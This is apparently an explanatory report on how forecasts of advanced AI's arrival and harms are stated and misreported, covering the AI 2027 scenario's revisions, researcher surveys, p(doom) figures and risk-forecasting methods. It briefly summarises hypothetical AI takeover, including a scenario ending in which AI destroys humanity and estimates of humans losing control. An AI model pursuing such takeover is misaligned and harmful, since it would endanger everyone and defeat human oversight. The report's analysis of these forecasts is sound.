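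Ranges were open to the same abuse. When senders could choose between an exact number and a range 10 points wide, those with a reason to persuade were 30 percentage points more likely to choose the range. Thaler and colleagues explain that someone who knows the chance is 57% cannot honestly say "66%" but can say "between 55 and 65%". This is a problem for the advice to give officials ranges. Using the hypothetical forecast with a median of 8 years, a company that opposes a law on advanced AI could accurately say that the technology "could take 15 to 30 years", and a campaigner for the law could accurately say "two to eight years". Officials could prevent this by asking every adviser for the same percentiles, such as the 10th, 50th and 90th.

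### Officials compared with other groups

Several of these teams gave the same tasks to people outside government, which helps in judging how much of the evidence from the public applies to officials.

| Measure | Officials | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Bosetti and colleagues: gain from showing every climate model | About 16 points | None among business students |
| Friedman and colleagues: change in support for the hostage rescue when odds were numbers | −0.9 and −0.8 in two groups | −1.0 among online workers |
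| Friedman and colleagues: loss of accuracy from estimating in numbers | 14% | 11% among online workers |
| Friedman: how often statements rated 80% likely were true | 55% | 55% among online workers, 75% among volunteer forecasters |

The hostage results come from the version of the scenario with a 65% chance that the hostages were at the compound. Officials responded like the public in most of these tests, so findings from the public are a sensible first guess when nobody has tested officials.

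Bosetti and colleagues repeated their experiment in 2016 with master's students from European business schools who had prepared for months to play negotiators in a mock climate conference. They report 140 students in the main text but 113 in the methods section. The students' first answers were similar to those of the Paris participants, but a quarter of the students adopted the models' forecast almost exactly, and in any given band they were about 20 percentage points more likely than the Paris participants to move towards it. The type of chart made no difference to the students.

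A test on students alone would therefore have suggested that the format did not matter. The students were less confident in their first answers and had no real country to represent, which may have made them readier to accept any chart. Because the format effect among the Paris participants was fragile, this one comparison cannot prove that officials need different charts. But it does make rankings of chart formats from public samples a less certain guide for ministries than the findings on overconfidence.

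None of these experiments set out to test legislators or their staff, and none measured whether officials could use a strongly skewed forecast. A direct test could give parliamentary researchers and civil servants the hypothetical AI forecast as a median, a pair of ranges or a cumulative curve. Participants would then estimate the chance that AI arrives before a law takes effect and give the date by which they would want the law ready. Friedman's experience suggests how to recruit them. Four military colleges included his survey in their courses in return for personal feedback to each participant, and in most groups more than 90% took part.

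## How forecasts of AI's arrival have been reported

Participants in these experiments read forecasts that researchers had designed for them. A minister is more likely to see a forecast of advanced AI as a title, a headline or one line from a survey. The best-documented example is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), because the group behind it has published its changing forecasts and a list of the mistakes it saw in the press.

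### A story set in the likeliest year

In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, a fictional company automates all of its coding, uses the AI to speed up research, and has superintelligence before the end of 2027. The story has two endings, a "race" ending in which AI destroys humanity and a "slowdown" ending. Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They called the story both their best guess and one of many possible futures.

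The year in the title of *AI 2027* came from Kokotajlo's forecast. AI Futures Project records that his median for the arrival of AI as good as top human experts was 2027 when the team began drafting in January 2024. By publication in April 2025 his median was 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. Lifland has since explained that moving the story would have meant rewriting a nearly finished draft, and that the other authors still thought 2027 plausible and close to the most likely year. The title's year was therefore Kokotajlo's median when drafting began, but roughly a mode by publication.

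AI 2027 mentions its authors' uncertainty several times, but they did not add a clarifying note to the foreword until 22 November 2025. The note explained that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were "somewhat longer".

### The "delay" of January 2026

At the end of December 2025 the group released its rebuilt computer model, which forecast a later date for the automation of coding. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* presented this as a delay to a "doom timeline", with autonomous coding in the 2030s instead of 2027 and superintelligence in 2034. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* opened by saying that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom", though the date he had moved was for autonomous coding. Further down, The Independent noted that the new model gave no date for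 AI dominating mankind, and quoted Kokotajlo as saying that his group's timelines had already been longer than 2027 at publication.

AI Futures Project replied with a list of errors in the coverage, naming the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post, the Daily Mirror and Inc. Some articles implied that the group had been confident about 2027. Some compared the old mode, or most likely date, with the result of running the new model on median settings, or with Kokotajlo's new median. Several treated the date on the model's website as Kokotajlo's, although the site at the time used by default the settings of Lifland, who expected slower progress.

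The choice of figures makes a large difference to the size of the delay.

| Comparison | April 2025 | Around January 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's mode with his new mode | 2027 | 2028 | about 1 year |
| Kokotajlo's median with his new median | 2028 | December 2030 | about 2.5 years |
| Kokotajlo's mode with his new median | 2027 | December 2030 | about 3.5 years |
| Superintelligence in the scenario with The Independent's new date | 2027 | 2034 | about 7 years |

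The newspapers were right that Kokotajlo's forecast had lengthened. The group admitted that it had not shown its new mode or its old medians very prominently, and it changed the website to open with Kokotajlo's settings. A journalist who saw 2027 in one document and a new date in another could not easily tell that these were different statistics.

The delay that newspapers reported in one forecaster's date was also small compared with earlier revisions, which had brought both forecasters' dates forward by decades. AI Futures Project estimates that Kokotajlo's median was around 2070 in 2018, 2030 by late 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021. The definitions behind these dates varied over those years.

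### Back to 2027

Three months after the "delay" stories, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a company's coding staff went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

Two of the revised inputs show how easily such dates change. The group relies heavily on METR's "time horizon", the length of software task that AI can complete with a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the time horizon that AI would need to reach, at 80% success, from three years to one. Suppose AI starts at 1.5 hours, roughly its level that April, and a working year is 2,000 hours. With the old inputs, AI needs about 12 doublings, which take 5.5 years. With the new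 ones, it needs about 10.4 doublings, which take 3.5 years. The two changes bring the date forward by two years even in this simple calculation, which leaves out the group's modelling of AI speeding up its own development.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become only slightly shorter and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. They lost that confidence within three months, after METR found in an autumn investigation that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, their August model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up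 by November.

On 10 November they announced that all of them now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They define this as the point at which a company forced to choose would keep its AI researchers over the best human team in the world. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Their 35–65% chance of arrival before 2028 is for a harder milestone, AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Readers used to seeing ranges of dates could easily misunderstand this range of probabilities for one date.

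Lifland and colleagues were fairly open about the basis for their forecast. Their extrapolation methods gave dates for the superhuman researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028, and they warned that they had published in a hurry and might have made mistakes. They also urged a pause or a substantial slowing of frontier AI development in the same post, so an official should read it as coming from people who want a particular decision. But the title, *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*, gave a year without a probability and left out their condition that nobody deliberately slows development substantially.

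That condition matters a great deal to officials because governments could bring about a slowdown. Nine days later, the headline on Croxton's article in Defense One again left it out, and used the term "superintelligent AI", which is looser than either of the group's milestones. As a forecast of the superhuman researcher, the headline's "as soon as next year" was too weak, since the group thought 2027 likely, not just possible.

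The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worried that some people were treating full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He rejected plans that need more time than that, as well as plans that fail if events take longer.

The August forecast probably gave too little weight to fast progress. A better format, such as a chart of the full curve, would not have helped an official who relied on it, because the distribution would have been the same. The episode supports Ord's advice to keep distributions broad, because even forecasters who revise their forecasts every few months can be overconfident.

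### Whether to name a year

Ord argues that listeners hear a named year as a deadline, and that if the year passes uneventfully, they may dismiss everyone who shares the forecaster's concerns. Writing in early 2026, he expected some of this to happen in 2027, because so many outlets had reported the scenario as a sharp prediction. He also suspects that much of the disagreement about timelines comes from people describing different parts of similar curves. One person may stress that AI could transform the world within a few years and another that 10 to 20 years is more likely, and both statements are true of Ord's own forecast.

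A reader of Ord's essay called it a bit disingenuous to name the most likely year. Lifland thinks it is fine if the forecaster is open about it and the year lies between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles. Another reader argued that forecasters should warn people about a serious danger that could come much sooner than they expect, even if the chance is below 50%. A third compared the scenario to a project plan whose steps add up to four months although the planner expects six once delays are included. The first reader was not persuaded. He thought the public would find even 2030 startlingly soon, so a later date would have given much the same warning and stayed credible for longer.

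Lifland's percentile rule works quite well on the hypothetical lognormal curves. The mode falls below the 15th percentile once σ exceeds about 1.04, so the rule narrowly allows a forecaster to name the mode of the middle curve and forbids it for the widest, where the mode misleads most. Kokotajlo's early-2026 mode, with a 27% chance of arrival by then, passes easily.

The requirement of openness is harder to meet. A title is too short to explain that its date is a mode. The group counted almost a million visitors to the scenario's website within weeks, but added the explanation to the foreword only months after that. Lifland later thought it would probably have been reasonable to push for a date between his own and Kokotajlo's.

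### Terms of office and percentiles

Ord split Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast by US presidential term, giving 28% to the current term and 35% to the next. This ties each share of the risk to the administration that would have to deal with it. It would also have made the November revision easy to follow. The current term runs until January 2029, so it includes every arrival before 2028. Its share has therefore risen from 28% to at least 35%, and possibly well over 65%, and it may now be the most likely period for AI's arrival.

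The format works less well in Britain, where a prime minister can call an early election, than in countries with fixed terms. It could also lead an official to read a 28% chance in this term as a 72% chance that someone else will have to deal with the problem.

For audiences with less time, Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040. This is short and shows that the date is uncertain. However, "can't rule out" is as vague as the IPCC's 2007 wording on climate sensitivity, so a forecaster should give a probability for the nearer date.

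One reply to Ord's essay proposed three numbers, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, because American colleges already report admitted students' test scores in a similar way. The critic of the 2027 date doubted this too, and guessed that more than nine people in ten would find three numbers more confusing than two. A fuller version would add the 5th and 95th percentiles. For the hypothetical forecast with a median of 8 years, the three numbers are about 4, 8 and 16 years, and the fuller version adds about 1.5 and 41. The three numbers don't describe the earliest quarter of the curve, so they wouldn't help an agency that should prepare for the 10th percentile, 2.2 years away. The five numbers would at least place that date between 1.5 and 4 years away.

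### One survey, several medians

Officials who distrust small groups of forecasters can turn to surveys of AI researchers, but these also produce very different dates depending on how the organisers word the questions and combine the answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the largest published example, a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. A newspaper could take 2027, 2047 or 2116 from its abstract. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, that unaided machines would outperform people at every task. It gave a 10% chance by 2037, and a 50% chance by 2116, that machines could fully automate every occupation.

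An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two milestones should arrive at about the same time. The 69-year gap between their medians probably comes mostly from the wording. Tom Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the raw answers and found another effect of question wording. The organisers asked half of the researchers for the date by which a milestone would reach a given probability, and the other half for its probability by a set date.

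| Milestone | Median answer when researchers named a date | Median answer when researchers gave a probability |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 50% chance within 20 years | 30% within 20 years, 50% within 40 years |
| Every occupation | 50% chance within 70 years | 10% within 50 years |

For tasks, changing only the form of the question doubled the forecast wait from 20 years to 40. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date for the same milestone moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. An official who saw only the headline dates would have noticed the change between surveys but not the effect of the question's form.

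The organisers then combined thousands of curves into one by averaging the researchers' probabilities of arrival by each year, which amounts to the blending that Ord recommends. Adamczewski took the median probability instead. Suppose five experts give 0%, 1%, 2%, 40% and 80% for arrival by an early year. The mean is about 25% and the median is 2%. If they give 10%, 90%, 95%, 100% and 100% for a much later year, the mean is 79% and the median is 95%. The median therefore gives a narrower curve, with less chance of either an early or a very late arrival.

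Averaging the dates themselves hardly works, because dates can be arbitrarily late and a few very late answers dominate the mean. The mean predicted wait for a 50% chance of automating every occupation was about 784,000 years.

Adamczewski combined the two milestones and used medians, which gave a 20% chance by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. The original method had given a 20% chance by 2031 for tasks. He had very low confidence that the median was the better choice and picked it mainly for convenience. For an official worried about early arrival, the median seems the worse choice because it discards the minority who expect AI soonest. No method of averaging can represent opinions on occupations very well, because the researchers' answers for 2080 and 2100 clustered near 0% and near 100%, and a figure in the middle describes few of them.

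Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the survey and found seven that gave a date for either milestone. Six gave only the earlier date, for tasks, and the seventh gave both. The sample is small, but it is consistent with his expectation that one headline figure will spread whatever the organisers intend.

He recommends giving two points on the curve and never the median alone. He suggests saying that surveyed experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but probably (80%) will be by 2103. This keeps some of the uncertainty, and the numbers clarify "unlikely". His shortest version, that experts think automation is most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103, seems much worse because it leaves out the 40% chance that the date falls outside that range, including a 20% chance that it falls before 2048. His longest version also reports the disagreement among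 experts. The middle half of them gave anything from a 1% to a 60% chance of automation by 2048, and a minister probably needs to know that more than the combined figure.

### Conditions and respondents

Newer surveys define the milestone more precisely, but their results come with conditions that headlines can easily omit. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes an April and May 2026 survey of a standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events). The institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI system on sale that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

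The panel forecast when more than half of its members would agree that such a system existed, rather than when the system would arrive. The median expert put the chance of such agreement before 2100 at 80%. If it did happen, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

Multiplying by 80% removes the condition and gives a chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The 50% point then falls in the late 2050s, so reporting that "experts expect AGI by 2050" would put the date about seven years too early. These figures are rough because they combine medians from separate questions. Experts could also argue for years about whether a system qualifies as AGI, so agreement may come well after it arrives.

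That same spring, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI at least as good as top human experts was about mid-2029, at least two decades earlier than the panel's. His milestone sounds at least as demanding as the panel's, so definitions can't explain most of the gap, and much of it must come from who was answering. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field.

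Forecasts by an AI company's staff can differ sharply from the public's. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of Anthropic employees and 39% of American adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff also expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. Staff at an AI company see more of its technology than outsiders do, but they also chose to work there and often gain if it succeeds. An official who reads that "insiders expect" something should ask which insiders, and what a different group said.

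### Whether forecasters cried wolf

Most forecasters have so far underestimated the pace of AI progress, although much of this argument comes from the worry that early dates will prove wrong and damage forecasters' credibility. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public expected much slower progress than occurred, and AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders expected progress to be a little faster than it was. Todd thinks that anyone who heard a leader promise something in six months and expected it in 6 to 18 months would have done pretty well.

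Todd's largest examples come from mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of this by the end of 2027 at 7%. He had also forecast that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, which was higher than most forecasters expected. AI reached 94% that September.

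The expert panel had similar trouble with a forecast only a few months ahead. In the spring of 2026, the median expert predicted that METR's 80% time horizon would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that METR measured a horizon of 3.1 hours on 8 May, while the survey was still open.

In January 2026, newspapers reported that the *AI 2027* scenario was delayed. Its predictions had been too fast, but not by much. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they raised the estimate to about 75% in July. At 65%, a development the scenario expected in a year would take about 18 months. Todd cites a later figure of 70–90% and ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts he examined.

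These scores are less decisive than they look. Most of the misses Todd lists share a cause. AI progress sped up in 2024, and many forecasters expected it to fall back at least halfway to the old trend, but it did not. The misses are therefore closer to one large surprise than to a dozen separate ones. In 2025 forecasters overestimated some measures and underestimated others. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that forecasters in one survey expected a score of 88% on a standard coding test by the end of the year, when the best result was 81%, but underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. The cautious forecasters were right about the wider economy, where Todd agrees that large effects on output and employment have not yet appeared.

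The scores also don't show whose arrival date to trust. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later, and found that the two groups had predicted the year's progress about equally well. Forecasters can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about when advanced AI will follow. Todd's results give officials good reason to distrust reassurances about the next year or two, but they do little to settle whether 2027 or 2050 is the better guess for advanced AI.

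## Estimating and stating the size of AI harms

Even if officials knew exactly when advanced AI would arrive, they would still have to judge how much harm it might do. Most public forecasts of that harm consist of a single number, a person's p(doom), and one such number made headlines in September 2026.

### "Over 10%" within a decade

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher formerly of OpenAI, resigned on 8 September with a post accusing the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed him and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years at over 10%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, and many people took Hubinger's reply for a blunder or marketing, weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public.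 Senator Bernie Sanders arranged to brief other senators on AI's dangers the following week.

Hubinger gave 10% as a lower bound, which is consistent with a belief of 11% or 90%. The headline of Maxwell (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, presented that bound as his estimate. Maxwell's summary explained that Hubinger thought current risks were low and that his figure assumed a lack of proper safeguards, but the headline omitted both points.

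Other well-known figures describe different events. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, notes that "doom" means extinction to some people and the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control to others. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026) reported a much higher figure in November.

| Speaker | Probability | Event, as the press described it | Deadline |
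|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | over 10% | AI kills all humans | within ten years |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10–20% | human extinction | none |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | "doom" | none |
| Nikola Jurkovic, AI safety researcher | 50% | "risk to humanity" | 2030 |

An official can't tell from such a list who is more worried, because Amodei's 25% may cover disasters that Hinton's 10–20% leaves out. Even specialists lose track of which event an estimate refers to. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) opens by attributing to Amodei a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades, but his estimate was for things going "really, really badly", which is far less specific.

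### A belief or a measurement

People who defend these numbers say that a probability is only a measure of how strongly the speaker believes something. They argue that a researcher who privately thinks the chance is 20% would mislead the public by keeping quiet or giving a lower number. Axios explains that inside an AI company, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. On this view, a number is a clearer way to say "unlikely, but far from impossible".

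Dean Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, grants that speakers mean their probabilities as reports of their own uncertainty, but thinks people hear something else. He points out that most probabilities people meet, such as rain forecasts, surgical odds and polls, come from a well-understood procedure, so listeners assume that an expert who states one has followed such a procedure. He imagines a financial adviser who tells a client there is a 0.05% chance of losing all their savings and later admits to having guessed. The client would be angry, even if the guess had been sincere.

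In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, software engineer Jake Gold (2026) makes a similar complaint about Hubinger. He argues that journalists and the public take 10% from the head of a safety team as an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Neither Gold nor Valentine offers experimental evidence about what listeners assume, but their suggestion is plausible. Hinton himself told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability "is really just making a wild guess".

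Finding a better way to talk about the risk is harder. Valentine lists four options and is lukewarm about all of them. A speaker can explain that no good models exist and then give a number, but people who quote the number usually leave out the explanation. A phrase such as "a small but serious chance" doesn't tell listeners what the estimate is. Readers in experiments by Juanchich and colleagues took "a small probability" to mean about 15% on average, so such a phrase might do little damage if the speaker believes 20%, but it would badly mislead listeners if the speaker believes 1%. A speaker can also cite a survey instead of a personal view, or refuse to give a number and say only that the risk is far too high.

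The first option seems best if the speaker shortens it. "My guess is 20%, and nobody has a tested way to work this out" is one sentence, so a journalist would have to cut it deliberately to lose the warning. The sea-level assessments are a reason to keep the estimate and the warning together, because most of their writers missed the meaning of a range that the IPCC had explained in a footnote.

### Whether the number helps a government

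In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and columnist Tim Harford (2026) objects less to the estimates than to the habit of exchanging them, which he doubts is a good way to begin a serious conversation about regulating AI. He recalls that the psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasters accountable by having them define an event, set a deadline and wait, a method that does not work when the event is everyone's death. He adds that people make predictions for many reasons besides informing a decision, including small talk, attention and reputation. Even an accurate forecast can leave out the question that matters. Harford gives the example of a mainframe computer company that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but never asked whether that power would end up in laptops and games consoles instead of its own machines.

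The events of September partly answer this, because the number did get senators to attend a briefing after years of milder warnings had attracted much less notice. Harford also worries that AI distracts people from nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers, and about the only way to check is to compare the probabilities of each. He quotes such figures himself, from forecasts that put the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause at 8.5% by 2050, with AI accounting for well over half of that.

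The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. A probability can come from past frequencies, as in motor insurance, or from a tested theory, as with the path of an asteroid. Estimates of extinction by AI have neither basis, so they rest on personal judgement, and nobody can check a forecaster's judgement about an event that happens at most once. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) adds support for this view, although Navaie takes the danger very seriously. Aircraft designers aim to keep catastrophic failures below one in a billion flight hours. Navaie thinks a similar target for AI would be meaningless at present because the field lacks base rates and well-defined failure modes, and the systems keep changing.

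Some decisions can be made without a reliable estimate of the risk. Suppose a safeguard costs £1 billion and would cut the chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, by a tenth of its current value. A government willing to spend £2 million to save a life would need the safeguard to save at least 500 lives on average, so it is worth buying if the current chance of the disaster is above roughly one in 160,000. Estimates of 0.3%, 2% and 25% are all far above that threshold, so they lead to the same decision.

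But the calculation assumes that the safeguard removes a tenth of the risk, which is as much a guess as any p(doom). Nordhaus makes the same point about catastrophes and policies. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore strongest against expensive or intrusive measures, where whether to act depends on both guesses, and weaker against cheap ones, which a government can justify over a very wide range of estimates.

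### Five per cent or nine

The results of surveys about harm, like those about arrival dates, depend on how the organisers combine the answers. The 2023 survey of AI researchers also asked for the chance that advanced AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 9%, compared with 5% and 14% a year earlier. A newspaper could truthfully report either that researchers were as worried as before or that their estimates had fallen by about a third.

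The mean was also higher than the median among people who work on these risks. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields gave a median estimate of 25% and a mean of 34% for the chance of human extinction or permanent loss of control before 2100.

The mean is usually higher because nobody can answer below zero, while a few people answer close to 100%. If 99 people answered 0.1% and Yampolskiy answered 99.99%, the median would stay at 0.1% and the mean would rise to 1.1%. An official who cares about expected deaths and trusts every respondent equally should use the mean, because expected deaths rise in proportion to the probability. The median protects better against careless answers, but it would stay the same if everyone above it doubled their estimate. The choice of experts matters more than the choice of average, since the medians of these two groups differ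 fivefold, though the groups were also asked different questions.

### Several thresholds instead of one

A table of exceedance probabilities gives the chance that harm will exceed each of several levels, so it doesn't depend on a single threshold as a p(doom) does. Forecasters have to define each level clearly enough that an outsider could check whether it has been exceeded. The probabilities should never rise as the harm gets larger, so the table also makes inconsistent answers easy to spot.

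In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, a weekly set of such forecasts made by AI models. Harford describes its thresholds as running from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to the death of a tenth of the world's population. The institute uses the median answer of the four eligible models that score highest on a combined index of ability, allowing one from each model family. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads sources and submits its probabilities with a short justification (*AIRO*, 2026).

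The Forecasting Research Institute also asks its panel of human experts about AI harms. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of its May and June 2026 survey. The table compares the panel's median answers with the AI models' forecasts from 10 September.

| At least this much harm caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage (experts) | about 16%, by 2031 | 62% | – |
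| A tenth of the world's population dead (experts) | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| A tenth of the world's population dead (AI models) | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The 16% is approximate because it combines the 62% with the experts' estimate that such an event, if it happened at all, would have a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031.

The table shows that experts think a serious AI accident or attack is more likely than not by 2050, and that a catastrophe on the largest scale is unlikely but far from negligible. A single p(doom) figure can't convey both. The largest catastrophe still accounts for most of the expected deaths, because a 2% chance of 800 million deaths adds 16 million to the average, while a 62% chance of 50 deaths adds 31.

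The experts' answers leave a wide gap between the two levels, and the chance of an AI disaster that kills a million people could be anything from 2% to 62%. Disasters of that size matter a great deal to health and interior ministries, which can prepare for them. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* gives a figure within this gap for one kind of harm. The median estimate of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity was a 0.3% chance each year of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. This rose to 1.5% if AI models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Over 25 years, a steady 0.3% a year adds up to about 7%, and a steady 1.5% to about 31%. A briefing that mixes yearly and cumulative chances in one table without converting them would make the epidemic look far less likely than the experts estimated.

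The assumed pace of AI progress can affect an estimate as much as the threshold for harm does. The institute also asked its experts to assume either slow progress, with AI only a capable assistant in 2030, or rapid progress, with AI matching or surpassing the best people at cognitive and physical tasks. They put the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 1% with slow progress and 5% with rapid progress. For 2030, the estimates were 0.08% and 1%, a twelvefold difference. An official who accepts the AI Futures Project's November forecast should look mainly at the higher figures, though that forecast, unlike the rapid scenario, does not include physical tasks.

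### How far to trust the AI forecasters

The main argument for using AI models here is that in July 2026 one matched superforecasters on the institute's own forecasting benchmark. Superforecasters did badly in Todd's comparison, however, which weakens the argument. Success on questions that resolve soon may also not carry over to a question about 2050.

The four models were also less independent than a panel of people would be. OpenAI made two of them and Anthropic made the other two, and all four searched the same web. They still disagreed, with forecasts for 2050 ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%. The institute reports the median, 6%, which the lowest forecast barely affects. The mean would be about 5.3%, so here, unusually, it is lower than the median. Harford's column gives the 2050 forecast as under 5%, perhaps because he looked at the dashboard in a later week. Anyone who quotes such a figure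 should give its date.

### Deaths or dollars

Many of these thresholds count either deaths or money, and the dollar value placed on a death can change what the forecast means. The Automated AI Risk Outlook treats 100,000 deaths as equivalent to $220 billion of damage, or $2.2 million per death.

Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). The experts gave 18 of these risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* counts as catastrophic, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of damage, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democratic norms.

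At $2.2 million a death, a million deaths equal $2.2 trillion, which is 22 times the money threshold of $100 billion. Americans alone reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, so five such years would exceed the money threshold even if nobody died. A minister who hears that experts see a 10% chance of "catastrophe" will probably imagine the million deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute's question has the opposite mismatch, because its threshold of 50 deaths is worth only about $110 million at that rate, far less than $100 billion. Separate rows for deaths and for money would avoid both problems.

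MIT Sloan reports that the researchers warned against combining the figures for the 18 risks, because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact. If each risk had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent, but only 10% if they all described the same disaster.

### Building a loss from its parts

Experts who can't judge the size of a whole disaster may still be able to judge the factors that determine it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks built this way. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attacks each launches per year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage from a success. Murray and colleagues first estimated these quantities for attackers without AI, then asked how they would change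 if AI reached given scores on two tests of hacking skill. For one of the models, nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates with confidence intervals, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. A computer then drew random values from each expert's ranges and multiplied them, repeating this many thousands of times to produce a distribution of yearly losses.

The experts' estimates of how much AI would increase the numbers of attackers and attacks and the damage varied far more than their estimates for the chances of success, which can't exceed 100%. The estimates also varied more as the tests got harder. Murray and colleagues repeated the exercise with language models playing the experts. The models' estimates were close to the humans' for the chances of success but often lower for the other quantities. The models also expressed less uncertainty than the humans, especially at high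 levels of AI ability.

A hypothetical example shows why that difference in spread matters. Suppose 100 attackers each launch 10 attacks a year, 5% succeed, and each success does £200,000 of damage, for a typical yearly loss of £10 million. Now suppose the number of attackers, the attacks per attacker and the damage per success are uncertain, and each has about a two-thirds chance of lying between half and double its typical value. If all three are lognormal and independent, the median loss is still £10 million, but the mean is about £21 million and the 95th percentile is £72 million. If the range widens to between a quarter and four times the typical value, the median stays the same, but the mean rises to £179 million and the 95th percentile to £519 million.

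A forecast by simulated experts could therefore match the human forecast of the typical loss and still miss most of the expected loss. Nobody yet knows whether the humans' or the models' uncertainty estimates were better calibrated. Nine people and one scenario are also a small basis for a general claim, and Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. Their stronger argument for publishing numbers is that critics can find the exact estimate they disagree with, which they can't do with a rating such as "high risk".

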